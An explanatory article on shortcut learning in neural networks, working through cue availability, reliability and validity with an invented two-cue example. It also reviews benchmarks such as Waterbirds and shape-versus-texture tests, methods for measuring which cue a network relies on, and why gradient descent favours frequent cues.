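# Shortcut learning in neural networks: reliance on frequent but unreliable cues

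## What is a shortcut, and when is relying on a frequent cue a mistake?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained neural network to rely on a property of the input that was correlated with the right answer during training, instead of the property the task was about. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network trained to recognise cows can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped failures of this sort from image recognition, language processing and game-playing programs under one name.

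A cue is any property of the input that carries information about the right answer. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a "feature". Psychologists and linguists call it a "cue", and have studied since the early 1980s how people weigh cues to work out what a sentence means. The core cue is the one the network is meant to use (the animal in a photo, for example), and it stays predictive when conditions change. A shortcut cue (the grass around the animal) works well enough in training but is less reliable than the core cue, or fails when conditions change.

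Grass is still a good hint that an animal is a cow. Someone who glimpses a large brown shape in a meadow is right to guess that it's a cow. So using a frequent but imperfect cue can't be a mistake in itself, and we need some arithmetic to say what the mistake is.

### How a classifier learns, and what its test can show

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. To build one, a developer collects thousands of examples that people have already labeled correctly. A neural network classifier is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. For each example, the formula gives a probability for every label. The training program then computes a single number, the loss, which measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label. It works out which small change to each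 weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes through the whole collection this way many times. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the correct labels, and nobody specifies which property of the photograph should determine the label.

Before training, the developer sets aside a random part of the collection as a test. This guards against a network that has only memorised its examples, because the test photographs aren't used in training. But a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts. If the cows stand on grass in the training photographs, they also do in the test photographs, so a network that detects grass instead of cows still passes.

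Animals have misled researchers in the same way. Geirhos and his co-authors retell the story of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination vanished. More trials in the same maze would never have exposed the problem, because colour and odour went together on every wall. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

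Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three do well on test pictures from the same source, so such a test can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position. As they point out, nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended answer.

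In real data the two cues usually disagree on some examples, so a test set from the same source contains some evidence of which cue a model uses, but the average score hides it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Training examples where the shortcut cue, here the background, agrees with the right answer are aligned examples; the remaining 5% are conflicting examples. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on a test with the same mix.

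The network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% on its worst combination. Errors on a rare combination barely lower this average. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that got every such bird wrong would lose about 1.2 percentage points. Training accuracy gave no sign of the problem either, because the network classified 100% of its training images correctly, including the unusual ones. Presumably it had fitted those few individually, without learning a rule that worked on new birds.

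Sagawa and her co-authors could see the gap because they knew in advance which background to look for and had made a test set with plenty of conflicting images. Someone with only the average score would have had no reason to look. We also can't infer what a network has learned from a similar network that had the same score and turned out fine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in every application examined, models with equal same-source scores could behave differently on tests of a particular aspect of their behavior, even when the models differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point of training.

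### Putting numbers on a cue

In the maze, odour was as good a guide as colour, so rats that followed odour made no errors. The mistake was people's conclusion that rats see colour. In Waterbirds, the background is right 95% of the time, but the bird always determines the label, so a network that relies on the background when the two conflict does worse than the training data would have allowed. To tell such cases apart, one needs to know how often a cue appears, how often it is right, and how it compares with the other available cues.

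The Competition Model, Bates and MacWhinney's decades-old account of how people learn to interpret sentences, distinguishes a cue's availability from its reliability. Li and MacWhinney, in *Competition Model*, define availability as the proportion of times the cue is present when the learner needs it, and reliability as the proportion of times it leads to the right answer when it is present. The cue's validity is the product of the two. MacWhinney, in *The Competition Model*, writes reliability as the conditional probability p(X|Y), the probability that interpretation X is correct given that cue Y is present.

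MacWhinney distinguishes between simple availability, which is how often a cue is present, and contrast availability, which is how often it is present and also discriminates between the possible answers. For example, English verbs agree with their subjects, so agreement is a cue to who is doing what. In "the cat chases the dog", the cue is present but doesn't help, because both nouns are singular and the verb fits either. In "the cat chases the dogs", it identifies the cat as the subject, because only "cat" is singular.

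Conflict reliability is how often a cue is right when it disagrees with another cue. It can differ greatly from overall reliability. Matessa and Anderson (2000), in *Modelling focused learning in role assignment*, describe an experiment in which people had to learn which of two geometric shapes counted as "dominant". The size of the shapes was a cue in every picture and was right in 80 out of 100, so its overall reliability was 80%. The cues disagreed in 25 of the 100, and size was right in only 5 of those, so its conflict reliability was 20%. Relying on size would therefore have given the right answer for most pictures, but usually the wrong one when the cues disagreed and the choice of cue mattered.

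Extractability is how easily a given learner can read the cue from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "availability" for how easily a model can extract and use a cue, and distinguishes it from "predictivity", which is the cue's reliability. Linguists use "availability" for the share of cases in which the cue is present, which doesn't depend on the learner. A faint watermark on every photograph in a collection has full availability in the linguists' sense but very little in the paper's sense, and a bright red stamp on one photograph in a thousand is the reverse. Here, "availability" has only the linguists' meaning, and ease of reading is called extractability.

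Extractability is also the harder of the two to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of "availability", in the machine-learning sense, increased when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. A measure based on how a model learns can therefore partly reflect reliability.

Two further quantities describe the learner rather than the data. Estimated reliability is the reliability a learner assigns to a cue, explicitly or only in its behavior, after the examples it has seen. Reliance, which linguists call cue strength, is the weight the cue has in the learner's answers. Researchers usually measure reliance with a cue-conflict test, in which they give the learner an input where two cues point to different answers and see which answer it gives.

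### Two cues, worked through

In an invented task with two equally likely answers, cue A is present in 90% of cases and right in 80% of those. Cue B is present in 30% of cases and right in 98% of those. Each cue's reliability is the same whichever answer is correct. The cues appear independently of each other, and which cues are present gives no hint of the answer. For a given correct answer, errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other.

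The validity of A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the validity of B is 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294. By this measure, A looks more than twice as good as B.

One learner follows A whenever A is present, follows B when only B is present, and guesses when neither is. A second learner gives B priority over A but is otherwise the same. The two learners can encounter only five situations.

| Situation | Share of cases | Accuracy, A first | Accuracy, B first |
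|---|---|---|---|
| Only A present | 63.0% | 80% | 80% |
| Only B present | 3.0% | 98% | 98% |
| Neither present | 7.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Both present, in agreement | 21.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Both present, in conflict | 5.7% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| All cases | 100% | 78.4% | 83.3% |

In the bottom row, using A first gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.07 × 0.5 ≈ 0.784, and using B first gives 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.833. The last term in each sum is for guessing.

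The learners give identical answers in more than 94% of cases and differ only in the row where the cues conflict. Both cues are present in 27% of cases. Within that 27%, A is wrong and B is right 19.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.98), and A is right and B is wrong 1.6% of the time (0.8 × 0.02). The cues therefore conflict in 21.2% of the cases where both are present, or 5.7% of all cases. When they conflict, B is correct 92% of the time (0.196 / 0.212).

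When A and B disagree, the learner should follow B because its odds of being right are better. A is right four times for each time it is wrong, so its odds are 4 to 1, while B's are 49 to 1. Under the independence assumption, the odds multiply when the cues agree (196 to 1, hence the 99.5%) and divide when they disagree (49 to 4 in favour of B). How often A or B appears is not part of this calculation, so once both cues are present, availability should not affect the weight each gets. More cues on A's side would change the result. Three cues as good as A, all independent of one another and pointing the same way, would have combined odds of 64 to 1 and should outweigh B.

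So using A is correct, but letting it override B is a mistake. In the 63% of cases where B is absent, using A is the only sensible choice. A learner that ignored A and guessed whenever B was missing would score 64.4%, far below the one that relies on A too much.

Validity is a poor guide to that error. A learner that settled conflicts between the cues by validity would side with A every time and be wrong in 92% of them. Validity is a fairly good guide to which cue to learn if only one can be learned. Using A alone, and guessing where it is absent, gives 77.0% accuracy, against 64.4% for B alone. Even for that choice, though, validity takes no account of what guessing would achieve. A coin toss printed on every example would have a validity of 0.5, well above B's 0.294, despite being useless.

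Training only slightly penalizes a learner for putting A first. Guessing scores 50%, the best possible rule scores 83.3%, and the learner that puts A first scores 78.4%, so it gains 28.4 of the 33.3 points available above guessing. A developer who sees a test score of 78.4% can't tell from it whether 83.3% was possible or the task was simply that hard.

Suppose conditions change so that A is right only half the time, while B is as reliable as before. The A-first learner's accuracy drops to 51.4%, barely better than chance, and the B-first learner's drops to 64.4%. The gap between them was five points and is now thirteen. On a test containing only cases where A and B conflict, they would score 7.5% and 92.5%, respectively. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained networks, where models that over-rely on shortcuts can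 be accurate on average but no better than random guessing on cases where the correlation is missing or reversed.

### Which standard makes it a mistake

The A-first learner in the example has two problems. It does worse than it could have on its training data, and it does badly when the data change. Researchers have based definitions of a shortcut on each problem, and these definitions don't always agree about a given case.

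Hermann and colleagues note that some reliance on the shortcut cue is statistically optimal when that cue is correlated with the core cue. They therefore define shortcut bias as the trained model's reliance on the shortcut cue minus the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data. By this standard, a learner that uses A only where B is absent has no bias, however heavily it depends on A overall.

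*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead defines shortcut learning by what changes between training and deployment (actual use). It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part carries during training, but carries none during deployment. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. If A is still right 80% of the time in deployment, it does not count as spurious, so using it is not a shortcut.

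Neither standard covers every shortcut. In the star-and-moon pictures, position predicted the label perfectly throughout training, so a network that used it was as good as the best classifier for those data, and comparing accuracy alone would reveal no problem. Taken strictly, the deployment definition also excludes this case, because shape already determines the label and position adds no information. The definition includes the position rule only if we assume that the network reads shape imperfectly. Relying on position is nevertheless a clear example of a shortcut, so the working definition has to include both cues that are less reliable than the core cue and cues that are liable to fail when conditions change.

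Calling a correlation "spurious" does little to settle whether relying on it is a mistake. In statistics, the word means that the correlation is not causal, but a predictor can use a non-causal correlation if it is stable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of bright nights and large tides, which occur together because the moon's phase drives both. A model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well because the relation is stable. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold on new data, a human would not have used it, or using it could hurt someone.

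All four objections apply to a well-known case in which a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise a metal token that hospital staff place in the corner of the image. The objections are still separate, because measuring a cue's availability and reliability in the old and new settings can settle whether it will keep working, but not whether a model ought to reason as a radiologist does.

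*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a search for such cues in the large photograph collection ImageNet, comes close to the lesson of A and B. It accepts that not every spurious feature is immediately harmful, since humans use context too, and it counts a feature as harmful when it is enough to trigger the label even though the object is nowhere in the picture. In one example, the classifier labels photographs of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". A bird feeder is decent evidence for a hummingbird if the animal is hidden or blurred, but a bee in plain view should outweigh it.

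### What the usual image benchmarks leave fixed

Cue A is present more often than B but right less often. The best-known image experiments on shortcuts vary only how often a cue is right. Every Waterbirds picture has a land or water background, and the shapes in the star-and-moon pictures always have a position. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that Sagawa and colleagues also used, the task is to identify hair colour and the shortcut cue is gender, which the dataset records for every face. The shortcut and the core cue both have 100% availability in all of these datasets, so validity equals reliability, and the experiments cannot study a "frequent cue" in the linguist's sense. Researchers can vary how often the background matches the bird, or how easy the background is to read, as Hermann and colleagues did by shrinking it or removing its colour.

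In MultiNLI, a third dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction. Unlike the cues in the other two datasets, but like A and B, these words are absent from many examples.

One image study is an exception. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern, such as a small square in the corner or a patch of random noise, to images from one class in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 small images. They varied the number of marked images from none to several thousand, which is availability in the linguist's sense. Then they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's probability for that class by more than a set margin.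 With the strongest noise pattern, three marked images were enough to clearly increase this count on all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so here too the usual score did not reveal the network's reliance on the pattern.

That is an availability of about 0.005%, so a cue probably doesn't have to be frequent for a network to learn it. But the pattern appeared only on images of one class, so it was always right in training. Yang and colleagues varied how often a perfectly reliable cue was present. They did not compare a frequent cue that is often wrong with a rare cue that is nearly always right, which is the choice between A and B.

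## How can we tell which cue a network relies on?

The A-first and B-first learners give the same answer in more than 94% of cases, and we can tell them apart only because we wrote their rules. A neural network comes with no written rule, so researchers have to infer one from the network's answers or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Most measures of reliance use cases where the cue either points to a wrong answer or is missing. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls these situations conflict and suppression.

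### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples

If someone has recorded the shortcut cue for every test example, the simplest measure is accuracy on the aligned examples minus accuracy on the conflicting ones. A similar comparison in the invented task gives a gap of 92 points for the A-first learner, which is right 99.5% of the time when A and B agree and 7.5% of the time when they conflict. The gap for the B-first learner is 7 points.

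Many papers report only worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and shortcut cue. The 60.0% for Waterbirds is an example. This measure is convenient for comparing training methods because a method can't improve it by doing better on the common groups alone. But low worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network relies on a shortcut. A network that was equally bad at recognising birds in every group, with 60% accuracy in each, would have the same worst-group accuracy.

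Even a large gap between groups doesn't prove reliance, because conflicting examples may also be harder. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give an example involving word overlap. In MultiNLI, a sentence that reuses most of the words of another often follows from it, so overlap is a shortcut cue. They trained language models on MultiNLI and tested them on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of such pairs from HANS, a set that other researchers built to detect this shortcut, and on 93.6% of those from MultiNLI itself. The gap in accuracy between pairs where the second sentence follows and pairs where it doesn't was 43.7 points on HANS and 3.5 on MultiNLI. For the smaller BERT-base, the gaps were 86.3 and 13.9 points.

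Many HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive or adverbs like "probably", so unfamiliar grammar may account for some of the failures. The MultiNLI pairs could make the network look less reliant on the shortcut than it is if they contain other words that give the answer away. Because the size of the gap depends on how the conflicting examples were built, it's risky to treat it as a measure of how much the network relies on the shortcut.

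All of these scores also require someone to know the cue and label it. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, point out that such labels are expensive and often fail to capture subtle cues. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) addresses the related problem that a shortcut can be statistically evident while nobody knows what it looks like. It applies automated concept discovery to a trained vision model to find candidate shortcuts.

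### Changing the cue and watching the answer

Researchers can edit a cue to create examples in which cues conflict, rather than collect such examples, and then count how often the network follows the edited cue. Mohammad and Younis (2026) did this in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* with models that answer yes/no questions about photographs. To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, they erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was there.

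A wrong "yes" isn't enough to show reliance on the scene, since some models tend to answer yes to anything. So they also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, and subtracted:

reliance = error when the cue misleads − error on the matched control

If a model reported a keyboard in 40% of desk photographs from which the keyboard had been erased, and a giraffe in 10%, its reliance would be 0.30, the difference between the two rates. Editing an image could itself change a model's answers, so two models were also tested on images with placebo edits. These edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

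Scores from such edits predicted failures in other tests. Mohammad and Younis measured reliance on a word pasted into the image, then ranked nine models they hadn't used to design the score. This ranking nearly matched a ranking by how much real handwritten stickers misled the models (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). But reliance on the scene didn't predict reliance on text. The correlation across 18 models was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. At least for these two cues, testing a model on one gives little reason to call it generally prone to shortcuts.

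Removing the cue altogether shows how much a network gains from having it and how well the network performs without it, but not what the network does when the cue is wrong. If we delete A from every case in the invented task, both learners follow B when it is present and guess otherwise, so both score 64.4%. Accuracy without the cue therefore can't distinguish the learner that misuses A from the one that uses it properly. The size of the drop in accuracy doesn't reveal the misuse either. The A-first learner falls from 78.4% to 64.4%, and the B-first learner falls from 83.3% to 64.4%. The B-first learner, which uses A properly, loses more because A contributed more to its score.

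Removing some cues also changes the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a sentence. Replacing Spielberg's name leaves a favourable review favourable, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. Deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else, in which case a network should change its answer.

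Two probabilities from the study of causation help distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that affect it but don't determine it. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the cue were replaced, among examples that have both the cue and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the cue would produce the label, among examples that have neither. A director's name scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because the effect of "not" on the meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. For a cue like negation, the useful test is whether the network treats it as sufficient, which requires examples with the same cue but different correct labels. HANS provides such examples for word overlap, but it is difficult to change the label without also changing the grammar.

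### Measuring reliance against the best classifier

None of these measures compares the network's reliance with that of the best possible classifier, the standard from the first section. Hermann and colleagues could make this comparison because they generated their own data. Every example in their main experiments starts as two numbers, s for the shortcut cue and c for the core cue. A positive number points to one answer and a negative number to the other, and numbers further from zero are stronger evidence. They convert the pair into a longer list of numbers and give the network that list.

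After training, they test the network on n artificial inputs, called probes, that cover the possible combinations of s and c evenly. Writing ŷ for the network's answer to a probe, Hermann and colleagues define

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ × sign(s)| − |Σ ŷ × sign(c)| )

where the sums run over all probes and the sign is +1 or −1. The first sum is large if the answers follow the shortcut cue, and the second is large if they follow the core cue. The paper doesn't spell out how it codes ŷ. It codes the training labels as −1 and +1, but doing the same for the answers would let reliance reach 2, and the paper gives a range from −1 to +1. Coding the answers as 0 and 1 fits that range.

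Four probes are enough to see how the formula works.

| Probe | Follows shortcut only | Follows core only | Answers 1 only if both are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| s positive, c positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s positive, c negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s negative, c positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s negative, c negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the shortcut sum | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the core sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reliance | +1 | −1 | 0 |

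For the network that follows only the shortcut, the shortcut sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, the core sum is 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, and reliance is (2/4) × (2 − 0) = 1. As long as both sums are positive, the probes on which the cues agree cancel out. Reliance is then the share of 1s among probes where only s is positive, minus the share of 1s among probes where only c is positive, so the formula amounts to a cue-conflict test. The real experiments used 900 probes, a grid of 30 values of s by 30 values of c, which allows scores between the three in the table.

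The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut cue minus the best classifier's. The subtraction matters because even the best classifier follows the shortcut cue when that cue is strong and the core cue is weak.

In one setting, the core cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut cue 85% of the time, and their correlation is 0.6 among examples with the same label. The standard formula for the best classifier on such data gives the rule "answer 1 if 0.27s + 0.66c is above zero", where s is the value of the shortcut cue and c is the value of the core cue. If s = 2 and c = −0.5, the total is 0.54 − 0.33 = 0.21, so the best classifier gives the answer the shortcut favours, which is 1. Over the full grid, it sides with the shortcut on 35 of every 225 probes where the cues conflict, which gives a reliance of (35 − 190)/225, or about −0.69.

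A network with a reliance of 0 would therefore have a shortcut bias of 0.69 in this setting. If the shortcut cue were also right 90% of the time, the best classifier would weigh the cues equally and have a reliance of 0, so the same network would have no bias. Hermann and colleagues also give a range of −1 to +1 for bias, but the subtraction can produce values outside that range. For example, if a network follows only the shortcut (reliance 1) and the best classifier follows only the core cue (reliance −1), the network's bias is 1 − (−1) = 2.

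The grid gives every combination equal weight, including strong conflicts that almost never occur in the data, so bias is better for describing the rule a network has learned than for predicting how many errors it will make. The method also needs data for which someone can work out the best classifier. For Waterbirds photographs with altered backgrounds, Hermann and colleagues reported a simpler measure, which was how accurately a network classified the bird when the background suggested the other class. With the full measure, they found that networks could be biased toward a shortcut cue that was easy enough to extract, even when it was the less reliable cue.

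### Shape against texture

The best-known cue-conflict test for photographs sets an object's shape against its surface texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the test images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the surface patterns of another. They tested convolutional networks (CNNs), for years the standard design for image recognition. Given a cat with elephant skin, a common CNN called ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", whereas people mostly judge such images by shape.

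The full test has 1,280 such images. A network's shape bias is the fraction of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this score is unreliable, partly because of its images. Style transfer separates "content" from "style" as another neural network represents them, which may not match what people mean by shape and texture. In their comparisons, networks' accuracy on the supposed shape cue tracked their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue partly tracked shape too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, had already objected that the texture cues contain colour and pieces of outline.

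Style transfer also doesn't control how much of each cue survives. In one image of a keyboard covered in elephant texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable, so an answer of "elephant" doesn't reveal a preference for texture. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

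Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise while its recognition of shape gets worse, if its recognition of texture falls by a larger proportion.

The test also counts only a small set of permitted labels, so a network whose first choice was "rabbit" can get credit for "cat". Kim and colleagues scored ImageNet-trained CNNs on conflict images with and without this restriction. When all labels counted, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so three-quarters of the answers matched neither. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, restricting the labels raises shape's share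 of the matching answers from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Half the categories are ones people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and half by texture, such as strawberries. The images present shape or texture in as pure a form as possible. The researchers find the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels and average 1/rank, rather than counting correct answers. A correct label ranked first earns 1, one ranked second earns 1/2 and one ranked hundredth earns 1/100. This gives separate sensitivities to shape and texture, and the researchers use their ratio only as a supplement. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

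Kim and colleagues then compared 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant increase for all four, and the older test for two. The two it missed had only three networks each, so that difference is weak evidence. They expected no effect from a fifth kind, which protects networks against imperceptible changes to an image. REFINED-BIAS showed none, but the older test showed a large shift towards shape. The clearest demonstration came from compressing networks by storing their numbers with less precision. As compression increased, the older test showed a growing preference for shape, while REFINED-BIAS showed falling sensitivity to both cues.

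For the ordinary ResNet-50, the share for texture was 0.77 on the older test and 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS. The two tests measure different things, so the lower share does not refute texture bias. A test made of pure cues measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone. The A-first and B-first learners are equally accurate when only A is present and equally accurate when only B is present, so such a test would give them identical scores and miss the difference in their behaviour.

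*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared conflict tests and suppression tests using minimal, tightly controlled images. It reports that standard CNNs still favour texture over global shape when the two conflict, even when the shape is clearly available. The results are compatible, because a network may be able to use shape but still rely on texture when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to distrust particular shape-bias scores, but a weaker reason to think the texture preference was an artefact.

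### Reading the cue from inside the network

Between the input and the answer, a network computes intermediate numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain information about a cue, researchers train a probe, which here means a small classifier that predicts the cue from the activations. (Hermann and colleagues use "probe" for a kind of artificial input instead.) If the classifier predicts the cue accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about it.

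Even if a probe can extract information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. The probe has its own weights, trained to extract the information, and the rest of the network may give the same activations no weight. If the probe fails, the information may still be present, because a simple probe can find only information that a simple formula can extract.

Joshi and colleagues show that a probe can mislead after an attempt to remove a shortcut. They added "!!" to 25% of the MultiNLI examples (the cue's availability) and made 90% of those examples "neutral" (the cue's reliability), meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. They then trained another model on a subset chosen so that "!!" no longer predicted the label. A probe could still detect "!!" in that model's activations with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 100% before.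 A second measure, based on how compactly the probe can encode the cue, fell from 47.6 to 10.2, so the information had become harder to extract but had not disappeared.

For word overlap, the same treatment left the compactness measure almost unchanged, at 3.6 against 3.5. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to overlap being a necessary cue: a network has to combine it with other information to get the right answer, so training doesn't remove it. They tested this idea on artificial sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers matched, and the presence of the number 2 was an irrelevant cue. This cue became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. In another task, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed the correct label, and the cue stayed easy to extract even when it predicted nothing on its own. High probe accuracy can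 therefore come from a shortcut, a cue the network needs, or leftover information it doesn't use.

Researchers can separate these cases by intervening on the activations. Joshi and colleagues used a method that trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe relied on, and repeats. Removing information about "!!" this way did not significantly affect accuracy on the task. Removing information about word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on high-overlap pairs where one sentence doesn't follow from the other. If overlap were purely a shortcut, it would have hurt accuracy on these pairs, so the network was using overlap partly in a way that helped it answer correctly. Even when removing a cue lowers accuracy, then, that doesn't establish that the cue is a shortcut.

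A probe is also a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. The LessWrong forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* tested this with 37 properties of text, such as language, the presence of code, and lying. In each test, two properties were perfectly correlated in the training passages, which were, for instance, all either Spanish code or English prose. The test passages had only one of the two properties, as in Spanish prose or English code. Both cues had full availability and perfect reliability in training, so neither quantity could explain which one the probe relied on.

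In 1,326 contests between pairs of properties in a small language model, a single strength score for each property predicted which one would win in held-out pairs. The predictions were right 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for a model retrained to classify the passages. But the probes' scores correlated only weakly with the retrained model's, so the cue a probe picks up is a poor guide to the cue the model would follow after retraining. Naming the intended property in the instructions usually moved the retrained model towards it but barely moved the probe.

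Lying was among the weakest properties, so a probe meant to detect lies could easily detect something else that merely accompanied them in its training examples. The work relied heavily on AI tools and involved no detailed code review, and the post puts the chance that its overall story is correct at about 80%.

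## Why does training favour a frequent cue over a rarer, more reliable one?

Ordinary training can produce the A-first rule, even though that rule follows the less reliable cue whenever the two conflict. This is because training improves a network in small steps, and at the start, learning to use a frequent cue brings more improvement per step than learning to use a rarer one.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. The training program averages this loss over the examples, and the small weight changes described in the first section follow the slope of the average downhill. This slope is called the gradient, and the procedure is gradient descent. If the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, the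 procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

With two possible labels, each training example pushes the weights towards making its own label more probable. The push is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. If that probability is 50%, the push has a strength of 0.5, and if it is 1%, the strength is 0.01. Examples that the network already gets right with high confidence therefore have almost no influence on what it learns next.

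### Cues A and B under gradient descent

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier trained this way. It multiplies each cue's value by that cue's weight and adds the results. The total is the natural logarithm of the odds for one answer over the other. In the invented task from the first section, a cue has the value +1 or −1 when present, depending on the answer it points to, and 0 when absent.

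Both weights start at zero, so every example starts at 50% and pushes with a strength of 0.5. An example in which A is right pushes A's weight up, one in which A is wrong pushes it down, and one without A does nothing to it. The net upward push on a cue's weight, called its gradient here for short, is

first gradient = ½ × availability × (2 × reliability − 1)

For A this is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.144. A's weight starts growing almost twice as fast, although B is much more reliable when it is present.

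Learning A also slows the learning of B. Suppose the program fits only A's weight until it settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model gives 80% probability to the label A indicates. The model then assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.5 where A is absent, 0.2 where A is right and 0.8 where A is wrong. The average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.338, down from 0.5, and B's gradient drops with it, from 0.144 to about 0.097.

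But it doesn't drop to zero, so B's weight keeps growing. With unlimited data and enough steps, each weight converges to the log-odds of its cue's reliability, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for A and ln 49 ≈ 3.89 for B. The odds, 4 and 49, are the ones we multiplied and divided in the first section to find the best rule. In this model, availability affects how fast a cue is learned but not its final weight, which depends only on reliability.

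When both weights train together with a step size of 0.1, B's gradient overtakes A's after roughly 55 steps, and B's weight overtakes A's after about 160, when both weights are near 1.2. Until B's weight is larger, the model follows A whenever the cues conflict, so its predictions match the A-first learner's and its accuracy is 78.4%. After that, its predictions match the B-first learner's and its accuracy rises to 83.3%. About 85% of the total fall in loss happens before this switch, so a developer who stopped training because the loss was levelling off could easily stop too soon.

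Stopping training early can thus leave a network with the wrong rule, but training for longer does not always fix this. Real networks often keep relying on a shortcut after their training loss is close to zero.

### Gradient starvation

A slowed the learning of B by only a third because A is often wrong or missing. If A were always present and always right, the network would soon classify every example correctly with high confidence, and B's gradient would shrink towards zero. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

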